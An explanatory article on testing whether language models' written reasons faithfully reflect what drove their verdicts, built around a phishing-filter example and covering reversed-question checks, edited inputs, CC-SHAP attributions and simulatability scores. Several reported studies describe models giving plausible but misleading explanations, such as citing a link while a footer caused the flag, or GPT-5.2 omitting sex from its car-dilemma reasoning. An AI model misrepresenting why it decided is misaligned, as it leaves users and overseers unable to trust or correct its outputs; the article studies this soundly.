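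Researchers also use edited inputs to test whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's other verdicts, which a later section covers.

### Asking the question both ways

A tester can also keep the email unchanged and reverse the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. They asked 15 models released by 2025 every question ten times, requesting step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

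In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly reasoned from their hemispheres and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it often argued that the comparison was meaningless for places on different continents, and again answered no. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but the two are inconsistent. In a larger sample of 200 runs per question, it answered no 99% of the time to one question and 63% to the other.

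Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no by at least five points across all similar questions, and its errors on the pair had to go in that direction. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%, or two pairs.

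They acknowledge that different wording may instead lead a model to recall different facts, in which case its reasoning would honestly report what it remembered. But they found evidence against this. Models sometimes kept their facts the same for one question and changed them for the other, and a model's internal activity partly revealed which way it leaned before it wrote any reasoning. Allowing models to answer "N/A" slightly reduced the problem for most of them but didn't remove it.

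For email, the questions would be "Is this email phishing?" and "Is this email genuine?". The prompt must define "genuine" as "not phishing", because otherwise a model could truthfully answer no to both about ordinary spam. Suppose the model answered yes to both questions about the payroll notice, citing the misleading link for one and the well-known payroll provider for the other. In both reasons, the model would have left out that the wording of the question helped to decide its answer. A tester would need to run the questions on a large collection of emails to establish that the model leans towards yes.

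This check takes little effort and no editing, but it would miss the error in the payroll example. The footer would push the model towards "phishing" however the question was worded. The model would answer yes to one question and no to the other, cite the link both times, and pass the check.

### Where edits can mislead

Unnatural text is a particular problem when testing phishing filters, because awkward language is itself a warning sign. If someone inserts a random adverb into an email and the filter flags it, the cause may be the clumsy sentence rather than the added word. Siegel and colleagues had a language model rate the naturalness of their random insertions and kept only the top 5%, because many in the top 20% were still very unnatural. Removing a footer is less likely to make an email look unnatural, since plenty of emails don't have one.

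Even a natural edit can leave behind the information it was meant to remove. If a model can tell from the sender's address that the payroll notice is bulk mail, deleting the footer will understate how much being bulk mail mattered. Matton and colleagues describe the same problem with a patient whose eating disorder a model could infer from her refusal of meals, even after they deleted the diagnosis. They also checked a sample of 50 rewritten questions from each dataset and found errors in 6% of the social bias questions and 10% of the medical ones, such as changing a concept in one place but not another.

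Features can also depend on each other. The table shows two other classifiers that might have given the payroll notice its score of 0.81, again with invented probabilities.

| Version of the email | Link and footer matter only together | Either one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both present | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Link fixed | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Footer removed | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Link fixed and footer removed | 0.28 | 0.25 |

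If the two features matter only together, changing either one reverses the verdict. A tester who edited one feature at a time would find that both mattered, but might report them as separate causes. Adding only one to a clean email would have almost no effect, so a tester who relied on insertions would miss them. If either feature is enough on its own, the email stays flagged when only one is removed, so a tester who removed them one at a time would miss both. Adding either one to a clean email would reveal its effect by triggering a flag.

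Testing every combination solves this for a short list of features. Four features give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the email, which is manageable even with 50 runs of each. The medical questions used by Matton and colleagues had about ten concepts each, so testing every combination would take roughly 1,000 versions of each question. Matton and colleagues leave joint edits to future work. Methods that divide a verdict's score among all the words, such as the one based on Shapley values in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), account for combinations differently, as the next section explains.

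The tester must also decide what counts as mentioning a feature. Automatic tests usually search the explanation for the inserted word. If the feature is a footer, this search would miss "the unsubscribe text at the bottom" but count "the footer is irrelevant" as a mention. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge mentions instead, but their early results suggested that this could introduce other errors.

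Finally, an edit can change the correct answer. Suppose a phishing email links to a fake bank login page. If a tester replaces the link with the bank's real address, the email may no longer be phishing, and a good classifier should change its verdict. If the model's reason cited the link, it will pass the test, but anyone could have predicted that result. The test also doesn't show whether the model reacted to the link itself or to the whole message becoming harmless.

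A genuine email is easier to work with in this respect. All four edits to the payroll notice leave it a genuine message from the same sender, so the correct verdict is always "genuine", and a changed verdict can't be explained by a change in whether the email is genuine. Fixing the link removes some evidence of phishing, so a sensible classifier might lower its probability a little. But it has hardly any reason to do so when a bulk-mail footer is removed, so a drop from 0.81 to 0.34 is strong evidence that the classifier relies on the footer when it shouldn't. A tester has to avoid edits that would turn the notice into an attack, such as pointing its link at a stranger's website.

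## Testing the reason by comparing word influences

Edits can only test the features that someone thinks of editing. A tester who never suspected the payroll footer would have changed the wording, the link and the bank request, seen small drops, and found no cause for the flag. Attribution avoids this problem by estimating how much every word contributed to the verdict. A program hides many combinations of words and reruns the model each time. It can do the same for the written reason and compare the results. In the payroll case, the footer should contribute most to the verdict, while the wording and the link should contribute most to the reason.

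### Shapley values

The usual rule for sharing out the credit comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's winnings among its members. If the members join one at a time, each member's share is the amount the winnings rise when that member joins, averaged over every possible joining order. For an email, the members are words or features and the winnings are the probability of phishing.

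The two invented classifiers described earlier both give the payroll notice a score of 0.81 because of its link and footer. In one, the features affect the score only when both are present, while in the other either feature is enough.

| | Only together | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither feature | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Rise when the link joins first | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Rise when the link joins second | 0.51 | 0.01 |
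| **Shapley value of the link** | 0.265 | 0.275 |
| Rise when the footer joins first | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Rise when the footer joins second | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| **Shapley value of the footer** | 0.265 | 0.285 |

Removing one feature at a time would have missed both features in the second classifier, but their Shapley values are large. The values are almost the same for the two classifiers, though, so a developer couldn't tell from them that removing the footer would get the notice through the first but not the second.

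For an email of N words, the Shapley value of word j is:

φ_j = sum over S of [|S|! × (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

Here S is any set of words that leaves out j, and v(S) is the model's probability of phishing when every word outside S is hidden. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the words in S come before j. A word that never changes the probability gets a value of zero, and the values of all the words add up to the probability for the full email minus the probability when every word is hidden.

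The number of combinations doubles with every extra word, so programs estimate the values from a random sample of them. SHAP is a widely used method for this.

### One score for the verdict and the reason

Parcalabescu and Frank, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, turned Shapley values into a test of written reasons called CC-SHAP. It has four steps:

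1. Estimate how much each token of the input contributed to the verdict.
2. Estimate how much each token of the input contributed to each token of the explanation.
3. Divide each contribution by the sum of the absolute values in its list, so that the lists are on the same scale. Then average the explanation's lists into one.
4. Take one minus the cosine distance between the verdict's list and the explanation's list.

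If v and e are the two lists, the last step amounts to:

CC-SHAP = sum of (v_j × e_j) / (√(sum of v_j²) × √(sum of e_j²))

The score is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they have nothing in common, and −1 if they are exact opposites. The payroll notice might have these invented influences, grouped by feature for simplicity:

| | Wording | Link | Bank request | Footer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the verdict | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
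| Influence on the reason | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The score is 0.095 / (0.768 × 0.612), or about 0.20.

It is hard to say whether 0.20 is low, because nobody has established what score a faithful explanation should get. Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models on five reasoning tasks, with 100 examples of each. The average scores for explanations written after the answer ranged from −0.27 to 0.26, so the unfaithful payroll reason would have been near the top. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used the same measure on six newer models and got averages from 0.04 to 0.95. On a task about how two sentences are related, which both studies included, the scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.18 in the older study and from 0.74 to 0.88 in the newer one. Better models may account for some of this gap.

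The method is also slow, at about four minutes per example, and it needs the model's probabilities. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) replaces SHAP with an attribution method fast enough to score tens of thousands of explanations.

### CC-SHAP on phishing emails

Kuikel and colleagues applied CC-SHAP to phishing detection, using 20 phishing emails from the Nazario collection and 20 genuine ones from Enron. They tested what they call the baseline versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and WizardLM-2 7B, apparently without the extra training on emails they gave these models elsewhere in the study. The table shows the models' average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

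| Model | CC-SHAP, phishing | CC-SHAP, genuine | Accuracy, phishing | Accuracy, genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.966 (0.030) | 0.978 (0.017) | 40% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.955 (0.052) | 0.974 (0.014) | 30% | 100% |
| Wizard 7B | 0.123 (0.091) | 0.192 (0.128) | 80% | 95% |

The Llama models had CC-SHAP scores near the maximum but missed most of the phishing emails, while Wizard caught most of them and scored far lower. Kuikel and colleagues conclude that a high CC-SHAP score doesn't always mean a model's decisions are accurate. One would expect this of a measure of faithfulness, since a model can faithfully explain a wrong decision. In one of their examples, a fake Chase Bank survey, Llama 2 was the only model to classify the email as legitimate, yet its explanation got the highest score of the three, at 0.991.

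We can learn almost nothing about false alarms from these results. On the 20 genuine emails, the two Llama models were 100% accurate, so they produced no false positives, and Wizard was 95% accurate, so it produced one. The score for that one email is averaged with the scores for 19 correct verdicts. Even if Kuikel and colleagues had reported it separately, one email would be far too few to draw conclusions from, as a later section on sample sizes explains.

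The Llama scores are also suspiciously high. Parcalabescu and Frank tested the same version of Llama 2 7B, and its explanations written after the answer averaged between −0.14 and −0.04 on each of their five tasks. The difference between emails and reasoning puzzles seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Kuikel and colleagues adapted the calculation, and they describe how they measured influence on the verdict in much more detail than how they measured influence on the explanation.

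Another possible cause is the normalisation. Llama 2 labelled 32 of the 40 emails genuine and Llama 3 labelled 34 genuine. A model that gives nearly every email the same label may hardly react to any particular word. Dividing by the total then makes tiny influences look as large as real ones. Parcalabescu and Frank noticed this risk and added a check for explanation tokens that the input barely affects.

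### What masking does to an email

To hide a word, a program has to replace it with something. Kuikel and colleagues used the padding token, a filler that normally makes texts the same length. An email with half its words replaced by filler is very different from the emails a classifier usually processes, so the classifier's output may reflect the unusual text as well as the missing words.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the classifier switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. An attribution method would wrongly credit those irrelevant parts with helping to find the tumour.

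They measure this bias by comparing how often a model gives each label on ordinary inputs and on masked ones. To correct it, they leave the model alone and adjust its raw label scores, z:

corrected scores = W × z + b

They choose W and b so that the corrected predictions on masked inputs match the model's predictions on complete inputs as closely as possible. This reduced the bias in tests on images, tables and text, including medical exam questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B. On brain scans, it also made the rankings from SHAP and a similar method, LIME, more accurate. For a phishing filter, the correction could remove a general tendency to flag garbled emails. But the correction uses only the label scores, so it can't identify which words are missing or restore the context they provided.

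Masking could also inflate CC-SHAP, because it distorts both lists. Suppose, for illustration, that it adds 0.25 to every influence in the two payroll lists. The score would rise from 0.20 to 0.69, although the reason would be no more faithful. This may have contributed to the Llama models' high scores, but we can't tell from the published results. A useful control would be to compare the verdict's list with the list for a reason that another model wrote about the same email. If that comparison also scored 0.9, a score of 0.97 would be weak evidence that a model's own reason is faithful.

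The result also depends on the attribution method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that different methods often disagree about the same model and input, and that some systematically give higher scores to certain words or positions. In BERT, an older language model, the position bias arose mostly towards the end of the text. An email's footer is also at the end, so a high attribution for a footer needs checking.

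### Reasons for flagged web addresses

Rashid, Ranaweera and colleagues (2024) studied web addresses in *LLMs are One-Shot URL Classifiers and Explainers*. Unlike Kuikel and colleagues' test, their study has plenty of false positives, but it compares each model's reasons with a different model's attributions. They asked five language models to consider in about 40 words whether an address was benign or phishing and then give the label, so the reason came before the verdict. They used 1,000 addresses from each of three datasets, HP, EBBU and ISCX.

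They also trained a separate classifier, URLTran, on labelled addresses and applied LIME to it. LIME makes many small changes to an input, fits a simple linear formula to the classifier's responses, and uses the formula's coefficients as attributions. A language model then extracted the parts of each address that the written reason had cited. Rashid and colleagues compared these with the parts that LIME had picked out, using Jaccard similarity:

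similarity = number of parts in both lists / number of parts in either list

For one address, the reason cited three parts and LIME picked out the same three plus two others, giving a similarity of 3/5, or 0.6. The table shows how often the average similarity for an address was at least 0.5. It also gives each model's average F1 score across the three datasets, which combines precision and recall.

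| Model | HP | EBBU | ISCX | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72% | 69% | 56% | 0.92 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69% | 65% | 48% | 0.88 |
| Gemini | 51% | 32% | 23% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 | 22% | 29% | 19% | 0.84 |
| Llama 2 | 6% | 8% | 7% | 0.68 |

Rashid and colleagues present this as evidence that the models' reasoning is logical and often matches that of a trained classifier. The results reasonably support that claim, but they don't establish faithfulness, because URLTran's attributions can't show what influenced GPT-4 Turbo. The most accurate models agreed with URLTran most often, but that may only be because they have learned more about phishing. If URLTran had classified the payroll link and relied on its misleading destination, the payroll reason would have scored well. Rashid and colleagues also acknowledge that LIME's attributions may be wrong even for URLTran.

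Rashid and colleagues' breakdown of errors implies that GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 58, 35 and 83 of the 500 genuine addresses in each of the three datasets, or 176 of 1,500. That would be enough for a useful study of false positives, but the similarity figures combine all verdicts. They also read the model's reasons for these errors and, taking them at face value, concluded that it flags genuine addresses when their domains are not widely known or their structure looks suspicious.

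Gemini's written reason for flagging a genuine American Express address was that "reconciliation" was not a common subdomain. Llama 2's was that phishing attacks had involved American Express in the past. Neither reason is good grounds for a flag, but either could be faithful. Replacing "reconciliation" with a more familiar word would have been an easy way to test Gemini's reason.

Claude's response to the same address ended, "The URL seems benign, but caution is advised." Rashid and colleagues' script searched the last 20 characters for a label, found none, and counted the answer as phishing. The script caused that false positive, and no measure of how the words in the address influenced Claude's answer would have revealed this.

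A better test would compare a model's reasons with attributions for the same model. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) and *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) both do this with SHAP on financial data, where each input is a short list of named facts.

### Consistent but not faithful

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and the earlier tests based on edits measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because none of them examines the internal process that produced the answer. They regard consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could use separate internal processes for its verdict and its explanation, and both might happen to respond to the same words.

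This objection is too strong if a faithful reason only has to name the features that caused the verdict. If removing the footer reliably reverses the flag, the footer caused it, whatever happened inside the model. The verdict's list in CC-SHAP can provide similar evidence, as long as masking hasn't distorted it. The explanation's list is weaker evidence because it measures what influenced the explanation's wording, not what the explanation means.

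Suppose the footer causes the flag and the model writes, "The footer looks professional, but this email is still suspicious." The influences on this sentence might be 0.05 for the wording, 0.10 each for the link and the bank request, and 0.75 for the footer. Comparing these with the verdict's list gives a score of 0.996, even though the sentence presents the footer as reassuring when it was the reason for the flag. Someone still has to read the explanation and check its claims about the influential words.

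A faithful explanation can also score lower than it should. For example, the reason "The wording, the link and the bank request didn't matter, but the footer did" mentions all four features. If each had an influence of 0.25 on the reason, the score would be 0.65. So it is doubtful that similar influences are necessary for faithfulness. Another problem is that when the model writes the label first, the footer's influence doesn't include any effect it has on the reason through the label.

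Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested whether CC-SHAP can identify a faithful explanation. They gave two copies of a model different false beliefs that led to the same answer. For example, one copy might be given the belief that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both would answer that she is not a singer, but an explanation that fits one copy would be unfaithful for the other. They then counted how often CC-SHAP scored the faithful explanation higher, which random guessing would do half the time.

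For explanations given after the answer, CC-SHAP was right between 34.5% and 89.8% of the time, across two models and four tasks. Both extremes came from a task about analogies, where a separate check suggested that the models often hadn't adopted the false beliefs. The range on the other three tasks was only 46.6% to 56.0%. CC-SHAP did much better than two rival tests, which were right at most 7.7% of the time. But those tests give coarse scores that often tie, and a tie counted as a failure.

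Different tests can also rank models in opposite orders. On common-sense questions, Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B had the highest CC-SHAP score of their six full-precision models, 0.946, but the lowest score, 61.6%, on a test of whether explanations mention the influence of a hint planted in the prompt. Qwen2.5 7B had the lowest CC-SHAP score, 0.039, but scored 87.2% on the hint test. The two tests measure different things, so a developer could make a filter's explanations look more or less faithful by choosing between them.

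Parcalabescu and Frank consider it an advantage that CC-SHAP doesn't require anyone to write edited inputs. But masking is a kind of edit, and Herrewijnen and colleagues include CC-SHAP among the tests they consider unsuitable for self-explanations. Its one practical advantage over a simple pass or fail is that the two lists show where the verdict and the explanation diverge. For someone investigating the payroll flag, the verdict's list is more useful than the overall score because it points to the footer, which nobody had suspected. Rerunning the filter on a copy of the notice without the footer would confirm the cause.

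## Testing whether the reason predicts other verdicts

A developer can rerun the filter to check the footer, but the payroll provider can't. It has only the stated reason, and would wrongly predict from it that a calmer notice with a straightforward link will get through. Researchers can test for such failures by asking an observer to predict a model's outputs on related inputs, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Simulatability is how well the observer predicts the model's outputs when given its explanation.

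### Predicting the model, not the right answer

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. An observer would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the observer about how the model decides. Explanations from the tested models often led to wrong predictions, and the more plausible explanations were no more reliable.

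Observers can also predict a model well without understanding it. If an email filter is right 97% of the time, someone good at recognising phishing can predict 97% of its verdicts by judging the emails herself. She would fail on the false positives, the verdicts that most need explaining.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, dealt with this by balancing their examples between a classifier's right and wrong answers, so that knowing the right answer did not help people predict the classifier's output. They also measured how well people predicted the output before seeing any explanations. In their study, 32 students predicted the outputs of small classifiers for film reviews and income records, with explanations from five methods. Only two improvements were statistically clear. LIME, the attribution method described earlier, raised the students' accuracy on income records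 by 11 percentage points, and a method based on similar past cases raised their accuracy on edited inputs by 10 points. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

A rise of five percentage points means more when the observer has few errors left to correct. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible. (Mayne also led the 2025 study of whether models know their own decision boundaries.) They call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

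NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.85, the NSG is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, so the explanation removed a quarter of her errors. A score of 1 means she now predicts every output correctly, 0 means the explanation made no difference, and a negative score means it made her predictions worse.

Removing one or more of the payroll notice's four features gives 15 other versions of it. If the features' effects on the raw scores add together, the filter flags the seven versions that keep the footer but not the other eight.

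Suppose an observer who has seen only the original verdict expects a flag when at least two of the three suspicious-looking features (the urgent wording, the link and the bank request) remain. After reading the stated reason, she expects a flag whenever the wording or the link remains. If the reason had named the footer, she would have expected a flag exactly when the footer was there. The table shows how many of her predictions would be right in this invented case.

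| Versions tested | No reason | Stated reason | Footer reason | NSG, stated reason | NSG, footer reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| The 7 with a footer | 3 | 5 | 7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The 8 without a footer | 4 | 2 | 8 | −0.5 | 1 |

Across all 15 versions, the test correctly shows that the stated reason is useless for predicting the filter's verdicts and that the footer reason predicts them perfectly. But if the tester had only used versions with the footer, the stated reason would have scored 0.5. The observer had underestimated how often the filter would flag these notices, and an alarming reason made her expect more flags, which improved her predictions even though it didn't identify the cause. On the notices without a footer, the same reason made her predictions worse.

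### Eighteen models and seven datasets

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six datasets were tables of details about people (invented people, in one case), which the researchers turned into short descriptions. From these, the models had to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, whether an employee would leave, or whether a bank customer would open a deposit account. The seventh dataset consisted of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit.

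In the six tabular datasets, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two features. Both questions were existing entries in the dataset, which avoided the impossible combinations that editing can produce, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. Five language models, four of which were also among the 18, acted as observers, using a model's answer to one question to predict its answer to the other, with and without that model's explanation.

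Explanations from all 18 models improved the observers' predictions on average. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. Larger Qwen models gave more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no such trend. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8%.

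These are good results for self-explanations, but some of the gain may not come from naming the right features. When a model had given the same answer to both questions, observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. A forceful explanation for an answer could make observers less likely to expect a change, whatever features it cites, which is how the unfaithful payroll reason scored 0.5.

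The averages also combine very different results. NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the car dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions much worse, with an NSG of −30.4%.

Mayne and colleagues found that 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations from the ten models in their main table of failures were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. The definition doesn't require the observers to have been right beforehand, so the explanation may not have caused every failure.

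In one car dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing into a barrier, which would kill four men in the car, and swerving into four women. It chose to continue and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, but the explanation had not cited sex as a factor.

Random variation in the models' answers accounts for some of the errors, but probably not most of them. For Gemma 3 27B, the researchers estimated that an observer who knew the model's most common answer to every question would reach an NSG of 91.0%. The NSG for the model's explanations was 34.9%.

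### Comparing self-explanations with other models' explanations

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even one from a model that had no access to how the answer was produced. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family. The substitute model had given the same answer to the same question. The table shows the average NSG for the top three models in each family.

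| Model family | Own explanation | Other models' explanations | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Rounding accounts for the small mismatches. When the researchers included all the models, the advantage ranged from 0.8 to 4.4 points.

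The advantage is consistent but small. The substitute explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain from the models' own explanations, so an outsider could provide most of what helped the observers. Reporting only the first column would greatly overstate how much self-knowledge the models' explanations show.

One example shows where the rest might come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised that she had joined recently, while Claude's emphasised her low salary and junior position given her age and education. When the second question described a similar employee with a higher degree and three to five years at the company, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Claude predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's second answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly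 from the other model's.

So the models' explanations reflect some of the differences between them. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of knowing whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour. Some models could have drawn on their private written reasoning, but the Gemma models had an advantage without any, as did GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the researchers turned their reasoning off.

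Even without any insight into its own decisions, a model could also write explanations that match them better than another model's would. Training could lead it both to give a lot of weight to how long someone has been in a job and to write about it often. This would help less with the payroll notice, because a model can associate footers with phishing without having learned to mention them.

The comparison also disadvantaged the substitute models. Each one was explaining its own answer, not the other model's, and had no record of the other model's past decisions. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because a substitute model that had studied thousands of those outputs might have done just as well.

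*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds odd behaviour in models and then edits the prompts to see what causes it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Each learned from 23,944 examples about itself and, in a separate run, from the same number about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The models answered yes or no instead of writing explanations, so this result doesn't contradict the advantage that Mayne and colleagues measured. But it suggests that a different model could match that advantage if it had enough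 examples.

Other evidence is mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model trained to explain itself does so better than another model trained to explain it. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

Even a clear advantage would not prove that a model observes its own workings. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could predict its own behaviour by simulating it, in effect working through the new case and reporting the result. The model would then have access that outsiders lack, but it would not need any internal representation of how it decides. For someone investigating a false alarm, this distinction matters less than whether the model mentions the footer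 in its reason.

### No separate results for wrong answers

Mayne and colleagues do not report results separately for right and wrong answers in the main paper or its appendices. On the six datasets with known outcomes, about 42% of the answers the models explained were wrong, so they had many of each.

Explanations improved the observers' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, averaged over all their predictions. This average doesn't show whether explanations of wrong answers helped, because it would be the same if they added nothing and explanations of right answers added about 19 points.

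Many of the wrong answers also differed from the payroll flag. A model that uses a junior employee's low salary to predict that she will leave may be making a sensible but wrong guess. The most natural reason to give for that guess could easily be the real one. A good result on such mistakes would therefore not guarantee one on false alarms like the payroll flag.

The researchers did compare the explanations with the models' stated confidence, which could be high, medium or low.

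| Stated confidence | Rise in observers' accuracy | Original answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11.9 points | 57.3% |
| Medium | 10.2 points | 58.1% |
| Low | 4.5 points | 67.8% |

Higher confidence went with more helpful explanations but not with more accurate answers. Explanations given with high confidence were more helpful than those given with medium confidence for every commercial model, but not consistently for the smaller open-weight ones. Low confidence ratings were rare. If the pattern held for email, a confident flag would be no less likely to be a mistake, but its reason might be slightly more useful. Confident answers may also be less likely to change, and confident explanations may stop observers from expecting changes.

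Mayne and colleagues randomized whether the explanation came before or after the answer but don't report results for the two orders separately, so we can't tell from their results whether explanations written after the answer were less helpful than reasoning written before it.

### Echoing the original answer

An observer who knows that a filter flagged the payroll notice may assume it will flag any similar notice. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured this tendency to repeat the original answer and separated the cases where that answer was wrong.

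The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The models explained their answers, either step by step or after answering. The researchers made seven sets of follow-up questions. Language models wrote three sets freely, and the other four came from specific changes, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. The observers were two language models, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1.

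The observers generally repeated GPT-4's original answer less often after reading its explanations. The table shows the change for the stronger observer with post-hoc explanations.

| Follow-up questions | Change in echoing, all cases | Change in echoing, original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | −9.1 points | −25.4 points |
| Written by GPT-4 | −8.1 points | −29.5 points |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | −9.6 points | −29.0 points |
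| An assumption reversed | −8.1 points | −2.2 points |
| A fact added | −2.8 points | −10.4 points |
| A key term replaced | −9.5 points | −14.9 points |
| "All", "some" and similar words changed | −5.2 points | −7.9 points |

In six of the seven sets, the explanation reduced echoing more when the original answer was wrong. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations are especially helpful in these cases. A false positive is also a wrong answer, so if the result carried over to email filters, reading the reason for a false positive would make an analyst less likely to assume that the filter will keep making the same mistake.

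But echoing the original answer less improves predictions only if the model's answer to the follow-up differs from its original answer. Hong and Roth don't report accuracy separately for the cases where the original answer was wrong. An analyst who read the payroll reason and expected a version with a corrected link to pass would be echoing less, but her prediction would be wrong.

The observer may also have used its own knowledge. An explanation of a wrong answer can contain a factual error that a strong model such as GPT-4.1 could recognise, and the observer might then expect the other model to get the next question right. In that case, the explanation would have revealed the mistake but not its cause. The payroll reason contains no false statement, so an observer could not detect the mistake this way.

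A third possibility is that the two measurements covered different questions. The observers could decline to predict, and did so less often once they had the explanation. If the echoing figures include only the predictions they made, some of the change could come from questions they had skipped before they saw the explanation.

The result also doesn't hold for all the models. With post-hoc explanations, the rate at which the stronger observer echoed GPT-3.5's wrong answers hardly changed, and the rate for Llama 3.3's wrong answers rose slightly in five of the seven sets. Hong and Roth nevertheless say the results for these two models mirror those for GPT-4. Six of the seven pairs of figures for GPT-3.5's step-by-step explanations with this observer are identical to GPT-4's, which may be a copying error.

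The researchers counted declined predictions as wrong, which also inflates the gains in accuracy. When the stronger observer predicted GPT-4's answers to the follow-ups that GPT-4 had written, post-hoc explanations raised the observer's accuracy from 62.2% to 80.7%. But among the predictions it made, accuracy rose only from 83.5% to 88.6%, so most of the improvement came because it declined less often.

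People gained much less. In a smaller test, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Some predicted correctly at first, then changed their minds because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. The misleading link could easily have the same effect on someone reading the payroll reason.

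### The choice of observer and emails

Explanations usually help stronger observers less. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash by 4.8 percentage points and that of Qwen3-32B by 11.9. In Hong and Roth's tests, post-hoc explanations produced an average improvement of 31.5 points for the weaker observer and 15.6 for the stronger one. Karvonen and colleagues found that models trained to explain their own behaviour wrote explanations that helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific predictions that were often wrong.

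A score therefore depends on the reader as well as the explanation. A reason that named the footer would be equally faithful whoever read it, but a security analyst who already suspected the footer would learn little from it, while the payroll provider would learn exactly what to change.

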